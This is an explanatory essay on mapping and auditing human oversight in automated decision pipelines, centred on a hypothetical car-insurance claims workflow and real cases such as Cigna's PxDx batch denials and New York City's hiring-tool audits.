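The physiotherapy tool gives people over 65 a report on their physical risks. The user does 12 exercises on camera with a physiotherapist present. One model turns the video into an animated skeleton. The physiotherapist checks whether the animation is good enough to use, and can ask the user to record an exercise again. A second, rule-based model then calculates a risk score from the animation and produces the report. Nobody checks the score before the user receives it.

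Fabric labels the whole system autonomous because the scoring model's report goes out unchanged. The label is correct under the definition, but it leaves out the physiotherapist. A brochure that said "a physiotherapist supervises every assessment" would be just as accurate and more misleading, since most readers would assume the physiotherapist had approved the score.

Labelling each step separately avoids both problems. The animation is labelled human-approved and the score autonomous. If the camera captures a patient's movements clearly but the scoring rules give too little weight to his poor balance, the physiotherapist will approve a good animation and the patient will receive a reassuring report. The separate labels also show that another checkpoint would help between the scoring model and the report.

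Jorgensen and colleagues recommend adding oversight levels to model cards. In a system like this one, each model's card would need its own level, and the scoring model's card would also have to state that the physiotherapist's check happens before scoring and covers only the animation.

### Whose approval counts

Fabric's highest level, human-led with AI assistance, includes two chatbots, one for questions about family courts and the other for questions about a local council's services. The human in charge is the member of the public using the chatbot, who can keep asking questions or request a human agent. No employee reads an answer before the user does. If the family court chatbot gave a parent the wrong deadline for filing a form, the parent might miss it before anyone at the organisation saw the mistake.

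Researchers who met in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, drew this line differently. In the seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues write that patients who use a mental health chatbot are not oversight personnel. That seems right, because people who ask a chatbot for information usually cannot tell when it is wrong.

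Of Fabric's seven human-led systems, four have a health professional between the software and the patient. In the other three, two chatbots and a writing assistant, the human is the user. This matters little for the writing assistant, because the user can judge a sentence before accepting it. But a map should show who is at each checkpoint and whether that person works for the organisation or is affected by the output.

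### What 20 volunteered systems can show

Jorgensen and colleagues recruited through personal networks, research partnerships and Slack channels, and then through the contacts of people they had reached. Twelve of the 20 systems came from the public sector and eight from healthcare, so the one-fifth share of autonomous systems in the sample may not hold for deployed AI systems in general. An organisation that turns people down without human review also has less reason to volunteer than a hospital whose radiologists read every scan.

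Practitioners supplied the descriptions, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not verify them and that organisations want to appear compliant. The researchers also asked less about institutional oversight in the early interviews, and their follow-up questions produced uneven detail. The results are sometimes inconsistent. The paper states that conditionally autonomous systems, apart from the insurance tool, follow only ad hoc practice, yet the entry for a call-centre assistant at that level lists data protection rules, a risk assessment and a procurement policy.

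The study also did not test whether any of the oversight works. In one workflow, credit officers have the final say on loans, but the flowchart would look the same if they had never disagreed with a recommendation. Fabric is most useful as a collection of patterns found in real workflows, and as evidence that discussing a drawing of a system can reveal steps that the people running it had overlooked.

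### The template from Dagstuhl

A flowchart shows where a person can step in, but not what that person knows, has time for or is allowed to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by members of the Dagstuhl group, provides a template for recording these details. The template divides the description into a task layer and an oversight layer.

The task layer covers the work that the AI system does or supports. Its four fields describe the task and its risks, the AI system and its known failures, the people who use the system or are affected by it, and the organisation's rules. The oversight layer has matching fields for the purpose of oversight, the tools that support it, the people responsible, and how the organisation arranges their work. A radiologist who uses a tool to read scans and also catches its mistakes, for example, can appear in both layers,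 as a user and as an overseer.

The template then describes oversight as a repeating cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, in which each intervention changes what there is to monitor next. Suppose a radiologist compares a tool's output with a head scan and sees that the tool has missed a bleed. The radiologist judges that the error could harm the patient, decides to override the tool and corrects the report.

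The same cycle can run at three levels. Real-time oversight, such as the radiologist's, deals with individual outputs and aims to prevent them from causing harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases, such as a drop in a tool's accuracy since the hospital bought new scanners, and can lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. On a pipeline map, only real-time oversight can provide a human checkpoint, and only for the cases the overseer considers.

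Gaube and colleagues also set out the conditions a checkpoint must meet to work in practice and not just in name. To monitor well, an overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs an action that is possible in the circumstances and the skill and authority to take it, and Michigan's examiners would not have met the authority condition.

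### What the hiring form revealed

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, applicants record answers to interview questions. One module transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, rates each person's fit from 0 to 100. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite, but can ignore them. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores.

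The completed form names an overseer at each level. The hiring manager is supposed to judge whether each applicant's score is usable, and has a tool that warns of poor audio and transcription errors. A technician watches accuracy and fairness measures across groups. Compliance officers assess whether the problems others report amount to unfair treatment.

Writing down these roles and decision thresholds revealed a risk that responsibility would be diffused between two designated overseers. The paper does not name them, but the technician and the compliance officer fit best. Both can stop the scoring module, but the form leaves every intervention to the overseer's discretion and gives no error rate at which anyone must act. If scores fell for applicants with a Polish accent, the technician could report the drop and wait for the compliance officer to decide whether it was unfair, while the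 compliance officer waited for the technician to establish whether it was real. The air traffic control form lists a similar danger, unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors.

The evidence that the template works is thin. Members of the group that designed it filled in the forms, and they didn't compare the results with oversight planned without it. They also deliberately left the forms inconsistent in detail to show the template's flexibility, which makes it hard to compare organisations. Still, the exercise needs only a document and a few well-informed people, and it usefully identified two people who could each leave a decision to the other.

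The hiring form also has a gap that a flowchart would fill. It puts the transcription and scoring modules in one field, "AI system", although the main risk arises when a bad transcript passes from the first module to the second. The form has no separate place to record that hand-off or who is responsible for it.

### A full map of an insurance workflow

Combining the two methods gives a map that shows both the route a case takes and the people who oversee it. Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) propose a similar "workflow record" in *When Does AI Augment Work?* for each process that involves AI agents. It would list the agent's tasks and authority, the points where people review or override its work, and what happens to unusual cases and failures. It would also include the time people spend checking and repairing the output, which productivity figures tend to leave out.

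One of Fabric's conditionally autonomous systems handles car insurance claims for a private company. Complex claims go straight to the company's claims management system, and simple ones go to an AI system. If a simple claim does not fit patterns the AI recognizes, the AI sends it for validation; otherwise, the AI writes a report. The company refuses the claim automatically if the AI's confidence in a denial is above a threshold, and a claims analyst decides the remaining cases.

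The map below shows 10,000 claims moving through this workflow. The volumes, owners and logs are invented. The fixed rule in step 1 is also invented, because Fabric's entry has no information on who or what sorts the claims. In this example, 60% of claims are simple, and 20% of those exceed the denial threshold. Each owner is responsible for their step and the hand-off that follows it.

| Step | Operator | Input | Output | Routing rule | Human role | Effect on the claimant | Owner | Log |
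|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sort | Fixed rule | 10,000 claims | Simple or complex | 4,000 complex claims to step 6; 6,000 simple claims to step 2 | None | None | Head of claims | Claim number, rule version, result |
| 2. Match | Model | Simple claim | Familiar or unfamiliar | 900 unfamiliar claims to step 6; 5,100 to step 3 | None | None | Head of data science | Model version, confidence |
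| 3. Report | Model | Familiar claim | Report that recommends payment or denial, with a confidence score | All 5,100 to step 4 | None | None | Head of data science | Full report, model version |
| 4. Apply threshold | Fixed rule | Recommendation and score | Refuse or review | 1,200 confident denials to step 5; 600 other denials and 3,300 payments to step 6 | None | None yet, but 1,200 refusals are now settled | Head of claims | Score, threshold in force |
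| 5. Refuse | Automatic mailer | 1,200 denials | Refusal letter | Closed unless the claimant appeals | None | Refusal (point of effect, unreviewed) | Head of claims | Letter, time sent |
| 6. Decide | Claims analyst | 8,800 claims, 3,900 of them with a report | Payment or refusal | Closed unless the claimant appeals | Human checkpoint | Payment or refusal (point of effect) | Claims manager | Analyst, time file opened, what the analyst saw, reason |
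| 7. Hear appeal | Second analyst | Refused claim and the claimant's objections | Refusal upheld or reversed | Reversed claims to payment | Review after the effect | Late payment, or none | Head of complaints | Dates, reviewer, result, reason |

The company refuses 1,200 people before anyone looks at their claims. Analysts decide the other 8,800 claims (88%). If they refuse 800 of those, 60% of the company's 2,000 refusals come from the mailer.

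The threshold in step 4 needs a date as well as an owner. If the head of claims lowered it and 500 of the 600 less confident denials now passed, the mailer would send denials to 1,700 people. Fabric's flowchart would not change, because it shows the branch but not how many claims take it.

The map also shows which mistakes a person can catch before they take effect. An analyst reviews every claim that the model recommends paying, and so can catch errors that would cost the insurer money. Nobody checks the denials that the model recommends with confidence, so the claimant bears the loss when one is wrong. Canada's tool for study permit extensions works the other way round, because it cannot refuse anyone.

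The Dagstuhl cycle adds the people who watch the workflow as a whole. For the same insurer, it might look like this:

| Oversight | Monitor | Assess risk | Decide | Intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Analysts read 8,800 claims; nobody reads the other 1,200 | Does the evidence support payment? | Analyst's judgement | Pay, refuse or ask for more evidence |
| Systemic | Head of data science compares automatic refusals each week by type of damage and car | Is the model refusing claims that analysts used to pay? | Must act if refusals in any group rise by a fifth | Turn off step 5 and send its claims to step 6 |
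| Compliance | Compliance officer reads appeals and complaints each month | Do refusals break consumer protection rules? | Must act on any suspected breach | Order the claims manager to reopen the affected cases |

The word "must" is meant to avoid the problem in the hiring form, where two people could stop the software but neither was required to. The power to reopen cases is just as important because, if the head of data science turned off step 5 on a Friday, an analyst would handle the following week's claims, but people refused that Monday would already have received their letters.

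### Why the appeal is not prior review

Fabric's entry includes an appeal process, and an insurer might argue that this lets every claimant take an automatic refusal to a person. Jorgensen and colleagues treat the process as institutional oversight and point out that it comes after the final output, so it does not change the system's level of human oversight. In a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg similarly lists approving an output and examining it after a complaint as different forms of human involvement.

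While the appeal is pending, a driver whose claim was refused may have to borrow money for repairs or go without a car to get to work. Even if the appeal succeeds, the late payment may not cover the loan or the lost wages.

Most wrongly refused claimants may also never appeal, so the reversal rate can understate the model's error rate even if the second analyst decides every appeal correctly. Suppose 60 of the 1,200 automatic refusals are wrong and one in five of those claimants appeals. The analyst corrects all 12 cases, and the other 48 people stay refused. The insurer's records then show 12 reversals in 1,200 refusals, or 1%, although 5% of the refusals were wrong.

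In a close parallel from the ICO's draft guidance, a bank's software decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and a person reviews the case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO concludes that the decision lacks meaningful human involvement. It also tells organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. In the insurance map, the log in step 6 is that record, and step 5 has none because no person was involved.

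The insurer could instead delay when the refusal takes effect. It could write to tell the claimant that it intends to refuse the claim in 14 days, and that an analyst will look at the file first if the claimant objects. This would help those who object, because they would get a review before the refusal. Anyone who did not open the letter in time would still get no review, as happened to claimants in Michigan.

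A simpler change would be to swap the two branches, so that the software pays the 3,300 claims it recommends for payment and analysts read the 1,200 confident denials. Analysts would then handle 6,700 claims instead of 8,800, and a person would consider every refusal. This fits Wu and colleagues' advice to delegate more to AI where people can easily inspect the output, errors are recoverable and the stakes are limited. A mistaken payment costs the insurer a known sum that it can cap. But the insurer would take on losses that claimants now bear, and would have to guard against people who learn what kind of claim the software pays without review.

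## How to audit a pipeline map

According to the insurer's claims map, 1,200 of every 10,000 claimants will receive a refusal that nobody has reviewed. The managers may have supplied a wrong figure, or the workflow may have changed since. An auditor can check the map by tracing refusals backwards, reconciling the counts, sampling for missing routes, testing the human checkpoints and questioning the owners. The insurer's volumes and audit results are hypothetical.

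The method builds on internal auditing, in which an organisation's own staff examine an AI system. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed that auditors set the scope of an audit, map the system and the people involved, collect documents, run tests, and then consider whether the remaining risks are acceptable. They wanted auditors to do this before launch, when a company can still change or abandon a product. A pipeline map also needs checking after launch, because people change thresholds, rules and suppliers while the pipeline is processing cases.

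In its playbook for managing AI risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests that organisations document how much oversight particular people provide, and keep statistics on overrides, complaints and how staff resolve disputes. It also suggests testing whether oversight practices are valid and reliable, and retesting them after major changes. The advice is voluntary, and NIST describes the playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps", so an auditor still has to choose the tests and decide how many cases to examine.

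### Following a refusal back to the claim

An auditor who starts with incoming claims and follows the map forwards tends to check only the steps it shows. Starting with refusal letters and working backwards avoids this, because the letters exist whether or not the map shows how they were produced. The list of letters should come from outside the claims department, for example from the company that prints and posts them.

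Suppose the auditor takes 10,000 claims from March that all now have an outcome and picks 30 of the refusals at random. For each one, the auditor finds out what released the letter, which score and threshold applied, what the AI's report contained, how the sorting rule classified the claim, and what the driver originally sent. At every hand-off, the auditor compares the value that left one step with the value that reached the next.

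In this audit, 28 refusals match the map and two do not. The first exception went to a driver with a dented door at 2:10 a.m. on 22 March. The AI's confidence in the refusal was 0.91. The map gives the threshold for automatic refusal as 0.95, but the log shows that it was 0.90 that night. In the second exception, a claim for a cracked windscreen joined the analysts' queue and nobody opened it. After 30 days the mailer sent a refusal, although the map has no route from the queue to the mailer.

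Both drivers received the standard letter, so neither could have known that anything unusual had happened. The auditor could tell only because the log recorded the threshold in force and the time an analyst opened each file. A "batch" entry like Michigan's would have shown only that software had closed the windscreen claim.

### Finding the other 250 refusals

Thirty cases can reveal a fault but give only a rough idea of how many people it affected, so the auditor counts the claims that entered and left each step.

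| Count | Map | Logs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims received | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Denials above the threshold | 1,200 | 1,340 | +140 |
| Claims sent to the analysts' queue | 8,800 | 8,660 | −140 |
| Claims an analyst decided | 8,800 | 8,550 | −250 |
| Refusals that no analyst reviewed | 1,200 | 1,450 | +250 |

The overall totals match because 10,000 claims came in and 10,000 decisions went out. The auditor can find the discrepancy only by checking the counts at each step.

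Some difference from the map is normal. If each claim had an independent 12% chance of automatic refusal, 95% of batches of 10,000 would contain between about 1,136 and 1,264 automatic refusals. A total of 1,450 is far outside that range. However, claims are not fully independent. A hailstorm can produce hundreds of similar claims in a day, so the auditor should check for such events before concluding that the process has changed.

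The auditor compares claim numbers to find the extra 250. Of the 1,450 unreviewed refusals, 1,340 appear in the log of denials above the threshold. The other 110 had all spent 30 days in the analysts' queue, like the windscreen claim. The auditor also finds that 140 of the 1,340 had scores between 0.90 and 0.95, all dated after 20 March, when someone lowered the threshold.

Comparing claim numbers can also reveal errors that cancel out in the totals. If the model had produced 250 fewer confident denials that month, the logs would have contained exactly 1,200 unreviewed refusals, and an auditor who compared only totals would have approved the map.

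### Sampling for routes nobody drew

Some undocumented routes don't change any count. An analyst might email photographs to a friendly garage for an opinion, or paste a file into a chatbot and ask for a summary. The claim still enters the queue and leaves it with an analyst's name attached. To find such routes, the auditor has to pick cases at random and reconstruct everything that happened to them, partly by asking the staff who handled them.

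The number of cases to check depends on how rare a route the auditor wants to find. If 1% of claims take a route, the chance that *n* random claims all miss it is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so an auditor who checks 299 random claims has a 95% chance of seeing the route at least once.

| Share of claims that take the route | Random cases for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
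| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At 20 minutes a case, 299 cases take about 100 hours. This is affordable for an insurer, but 2,995 cases may not be.

The 95% applies to each route individually. If five undocumented routes each take a separate 1% of claims, the chance of encountering all five is only a little over three-quarters. Auditors also have to recognise a route when they encounter it, which is hard if an analyst doesn't mention the chatbot.

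The source of the sample matters just as much. The 110 expired claims are 1.1% of the total, so a random sample of 299 from all 10,000 would probably include at least one. A sample from the log of analysts' decisions would include none, because no analyst decided them.

Sampling more heavily where people can be harmed makes rare routes easier to find. Suppose an undocumented rule refuses the claims of 20 drivers whose policies changed hands during the year. A sample of 299 from all claims has about a 45% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 299 from the roughly 2,250 refusals has about a 94% chance. EDPS similarly recommends more sampling where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low. When the auditor finds a harmful route, the insurer has to search for everyone who went through it, because people outside the sample may otherwise have no remedy.

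### Testing the human checkpoints

The map shows analysts deciding every claim that the mailer does not refuse. The auditor can test whether the analysts are a real safeguard by examining how long they spend on each claim, how often they overturn the AI's recommendation, and whether they notice errors.

Time per case is the easiest to estimate. If 12 analysts each spend six hours a day on files for 20 days, they have 1,440 hours for 8,550 claims, or about ten minutes each. Analysts could still be spending 20 minutes on complex claims and 40 seconds on those that come with an AI report, so the auditor should calculate separate averages for the two groups. Very short times are better evidence than long ones, because nobody can assess a damaged car in two seconds, while a file that was open for ten minutes may not have been read for that long.

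An override rate is harder to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. That rate alone can't show whether the officers deferred to the software or agreed with it.

Planted errors can show whether analysts catch the AI's mistakes. The auditor writes 60 fictitious claims, each with an AI report that contains a mistake, and mixes them into the analysts' normal work. A separate marker on these claims stops the system from paying them or sending letters. Airports use a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of bags at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn at once whether they caught or missed one.

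Suppose the analysts catch 42 of the 60 errors, or 70%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is about 57% to 80%. The auditor should also plant 60 claims with correct reports, because an analyst could catch every error by rejecting every report, which would make the review useless.

The detection rate also helps to interpret the override rate. Suppose analysts correctly overturned 78 of the AI's recommendations in the same batch and overturned no others. If they catch 70% of wrong recommendations, there were about 111 wrong ones (78 ÷ 0.70), and they missed about 33. The ends of the interval give a range of about 19 to 58 missed errors. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, so the auditor should base the planted errors on mistakes found in earlier appeals.

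Another test is to give the same 200 claims to two analysts who can't see each other's answers. If they disagree on 30, the outcome for 15% of drivers depends on which analyst reviews the claim. Planted errors would not show this, because they test only whether analysts notice clear mistakes.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

A checkpoint at the US health insurer Cigna would have failed the time test. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system flags claims for tests and procedures that are not on the company's accepted list for the patient's diagnosis. In a 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

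Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year, which would have taken about 40 hours. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

The doctors were a checkpoint in name only. A map based on Cigna's formal process would have shown a medical director before every denial, and each letter carried a doctor's signature. An auditor would have needed the time spent per case, or an account from someone who did the work, to discover that the signature did not represent a judgement about the patient.

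Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these letters after a blood test confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

Costs may explain why the review was so cursory. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it estimated this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives said that processing a denial the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars. If so, a proper review of each claim would have cost more than the denial saved.

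Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. The last objection is fair, so the point of effect is an unexpected bill. The stated purpose of PxDx is compatible with the reporting, since software that approves matching claims can also send the others for bulk denial. Cigna declined to answer further questions, and the number of claims PxDx approved is unknown, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share it refused.

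Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, both Cigna customers, sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that Cigna broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and let other claims proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

Appeals would have been a poor way to measure the system's errors. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Appeal rates elsewhere vary widely. PBS News Hour cites federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million insurance denials in 2021. In Cigna's plans for Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, customers appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance. About 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to figures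 cited by a congressional committee and reported by ProPublica. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80% cannot be applied to those who didn't. An auditor would learn more by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials from scratch.

### Twelve assumptions to test

Speed is only one way for a checkpoint to fail. EDPS describes twelve common assumptions about human oversight that often turn out to be false. Each of them suggests a test for the insurer:

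| False assumption | Test at the insurer |
|---|---|
| The software will meet only the conditions its designers expected | Count claims for types of car or damage missing from the training data |
| The software will hand unusual cases to a person | Plant some very odd claims and see where they go |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Compare analysts' decisions with and without the AI's report |
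| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Check whether anyone judged the claim before the letter went out |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Ask what happened to analysts who often overturned the AI |
| People and software work better together | Compare the accuracy of the analysts, the AI and the two combined |
| Reviewers have the means to override the software | Watch an analyst overturn a recommendation and time it |
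| Explanations improve oversight | Plant wrong recommendations with convincing reasons |
| Oversight makes up for faulty software | Measure the AI's errors before any analyst sees them |
| Reviewers know what to do | Ask analysts when they should reject a recommendation |
| Reviewers are able to do it | Plant errors at the end of a long shift |
| Reviewers have suitable intentions | Read their targets and bonus rules |

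EDPS gives an example for each assumption. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or banned changes. An auditor who checked only for an override button would have missed these obstacles.

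Explanations can also worsen people's decisions. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, incorrect recommendations with simple, easily understood explanations made the clinicians' choices less accurate. The insurer's analysts may face the same problem, because its AI writes a report on every familiar claim.

Reviewers' intentions are the hardest to test, because analysts may see nothing wrong with putting their employer first. EDPS cites a study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom saw recommendations from a biased system and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals showed no preference for the fair recommendations and put the company's interests ahead of fairness. If the insurer pays bonuses for low claim costs, its analysts may catch mistaken payments more often than mistaken denials, so the auditor should plant both kinds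 of error and report the detection rates separately.

The examples show that each assumption can fail, but not how often. The table works best as a list of questions about a particular checkpoint.

### Asking the owners

The audit has found 140 refusals under a lowered threshold and 110 claims that expired in a queue. The map lists the head of claims as owner of the threshold and the claims manager as owner of the queue. The auditor asks each of them in an interview what they are responsible for, without showing them the map.

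The head of claims knows about the threshold but believes it is still 0.95. A data scientist lowered it on 20 March to shorten the analysts' queue and told only the claims manager. The claims manager knows that the queue is too long but has never heard of the 30-day limit, which is a default setting in the claims software. Nobody at the insurer chose it, so they didn't think to put it on the map.

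Owners also need to be able to take the actions the map assigns to them. According to the map, the head of data science can turn off automatic refusals, so the auditor asks for a demonstration on a test system, ideally on a Friday afternoon. If turning them off takes four hours and a call to the software supplier, the insurer would keep sending refusals for those four hours in a real emergency.

Some organisations ask reviewers to accept responsibility in writing. The State of Oregon's *Human in the Loop Documentation* says reviewers should be able to tell themselves before releasing AI-assisted work: "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that." Such a statement makes the duty hard to overlook, but it could be unfair to someone who has 40 seconds per file or cannot change the result. The EDPS warns against blaming operators for failures that come from training, tools or workload.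 The insurer should give an owner the time to review files and the authority to change results before asking for a signature.

After this step, the insurer knows whom to put in charge of the 30-day limit and how to correct the map. It also has the claim numbers of 250 drivers whose files an analyst should open.

### What makes a log usable as evidence

Almost every check so far relied on the insurer's logs, so an auditor needs to know that they are complete and unaltered. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a design for audit trails, which are chronological records that reveal tampering and combine technical events, such as a new model version, with human decisions about them.

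Three kinds of human decision get their own entries. An approval authorises something, such as a model's release. A waiver permits an exception to the normal rules for a limited time or purpose. An attestation states that something is true, such as that an evaluation is complete. Each entry gives the person responsible, their reasons and the scope of the decision. The insurer's log recorded that the threshold fell to 0.90 on 20 March. With this design, the auditor would also have seen immediately that the change had no recorded approval. The design also lets an organisation require an approval before any new version goes live.

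The trail uses hashes to reveal tampering. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of text, and changing a single character produces a completely different code. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, which links the entries in a chain. If someone changed the dented-door claim's score from 0.91 to 0.96 to hide the lowered threshold, the entry's new hash would no longer match the one stored in the next entry. An auditor can recalculate the whole chain and find the first mismatch.

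A chain that only the insurer holds offers weaker protection, because someone with full access could alter an entry and recalculate every later code, or delete the most recent entries and leave a shorter but valid chain. The insurer can prevent both by sending the latest code to an outside organisation every day. Ojewale and colleagues mention external timestamping services as an option.

A chain also cannot show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the software recorded an analyst's name on every refusal, the log could be intact and still misleading. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. The auditor still has to compare the log with letters, payments and interviews.

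When a pipeline crosses company boundaries, suppliers may also refuse to share their logs. Under the proposed design, a supplier can publish a signed reference to a log entry along with a few harmless details, such as a model's version number. An auditor can then confirm, without reading the confidential parts, that the entry exists and has not changed. The auditor would learn which model version produced a driver's score, but not why the score was high.

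Ojewale and colleagues built a small prototype that records events during a model's training and use, but they did not test it in a real audit. The insurer would still need to use the same claim number at every step, just as the council's three benefit systems needed a shared case number. NIST advises organisations that shut down or bypass an AI system to preserve materials for "forensic, regulatory, and legal review". The insurer should likewise keep its logs whenever it replaces a model, since a driver may appeal months later.

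### What New York City's hiring audits leave out

A legally required audit can leave most of a pipeline unexamined. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city.

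The auditor compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity. For a tool that gives scores, the city's rules use the share of each group that scores above the median. If half of the employer's 500 applicants are women, and 120 women and 130 men score above the median, the rates are 48% for women and 52% for men. The ratio between them is 0.92, which looks reassuring.

But the employer's ranking rule passes on only the top 40. If those 40 include 12 women and 28 men, the rates are 4.8% and 11.2%, and the ratio is 0.43, below the 0.80 benchmark in US guidelines. Both sets of figures come from the same scores. An accurate audit of the tool could still miss the difference, because the cut-off is applied in the next step of the pipeline.

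The required audit also does not cover the recruiter's choices, the 460 refusals that nobody reviews, or a parser that leaves fields blank. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. Employers judge for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough to fall under the law.

Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for it. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department also relied heavily on complaints, but candidates who receive no notice may not know they have anything to complain about.

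Auditing one tool is still worthwhile because it takes less work than auditing a pipeline and can reveal a model that is biased across the whole range of scores. An employer could learn much more by repeating the comparison after each step, from the parsed CVs to the final invitations.

### When records change the work they describe

Keeping records for an audit can change how people work. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 called the changes positive. Twenty-two said employees had changed their behaviour. Some became more careful, while others became less active or, in one account, "depressed and less focused".

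Twenty-three respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversing the changes after the audit. An auditor who checked the records only on the day of the audit would have found nothing wrong.

The survey is better evidence that such behaviour exists than of how common it is. Chappidi and colleagues recruited participants through an online platform, and most had no more than five years' experience. The 23 respondents reported seeing resistance, which does not mean that 23% of employees resist.

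Still, the objection applies to the insurer, because analysts who learn that the auditor measures how long they keep files open will keep them open longer. Records can also create bad incentives from the start. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled, which may have encouraged the speed that later looked so damaging.

Some kinds of evidence are harder to manipulate. An append-only log, where staff can add entries but not change old ones, would record both the mass changes and their reversal. Analysts would also find it difficult to fake the detection of a planted error without reading the file, although they may learn to recognise planted claims if the auditor reuses the same template. Comparing the insurer's records with the printing company's list of letters helps because the analysts do not control that list.

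The insurer should also limit what managers can do with the results. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance. If analysts expect planted errors to affect their pay, they have a reason to warn one another. The auditor could give managers only the detection rate for the whole team and let each analyst see their own mistakes privately. That would make it harder to identify one careless analyst, but I think the trade-off is usually worthwhile, since the audit is meant to test whether the checkpoint works.

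### Auditors who depend on the people they audit

The insurer chooses its auditor, pays for the audit and supplies most of the data. An outside auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, and so does an employee whose career depends on the insurer. Under New York City's law, too, the employer or the tool's supplier usually pays for the audit. Findings can vary widely between reviewers even when neither works for the companies under review. One review of 32 companies found one case of non-compliance, while another review of the same companies found 17.

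PxDx is an even more worrying example, because journalists got the evidence from former employees and internal documents. An auditor working for Cigna would have needed the company to hand over the same scorecards.

It helps to have different teams handle development, risk management and auditing, as in some organisations NIST describes, though NIST says this may be impractical for smaller ones. EDPS calls for regular external audits and discusses a proposal to limit how long auditors and other overseers serve, so they do not grow too close to the organisation.

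External auditors know less about the software and visit rarely, and staff may be guarded with them. Raji and colleagues proposed internal audits partly because insiders can see a system's design before its release. At the insurer, internal auditors could run the planted-error tests throughout the year, since they know which mistakes are realistic. An external auditor could then select the random cases, get the list of refusals directly from the printing company, and repeat some of the internal tests.

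The contract should protect the external auditor's access and let them publish their findings without the insurer's approval. It could also fix the fee in advance and appoint the auditor for a single term of several years, so that they would not be hoping for renewal. The insurer could still withhold a log, so the auditor's report should list every record they requested and did not receive, with the number of claims affected. A regulator or a driver's lawyer would then know what to ask for.
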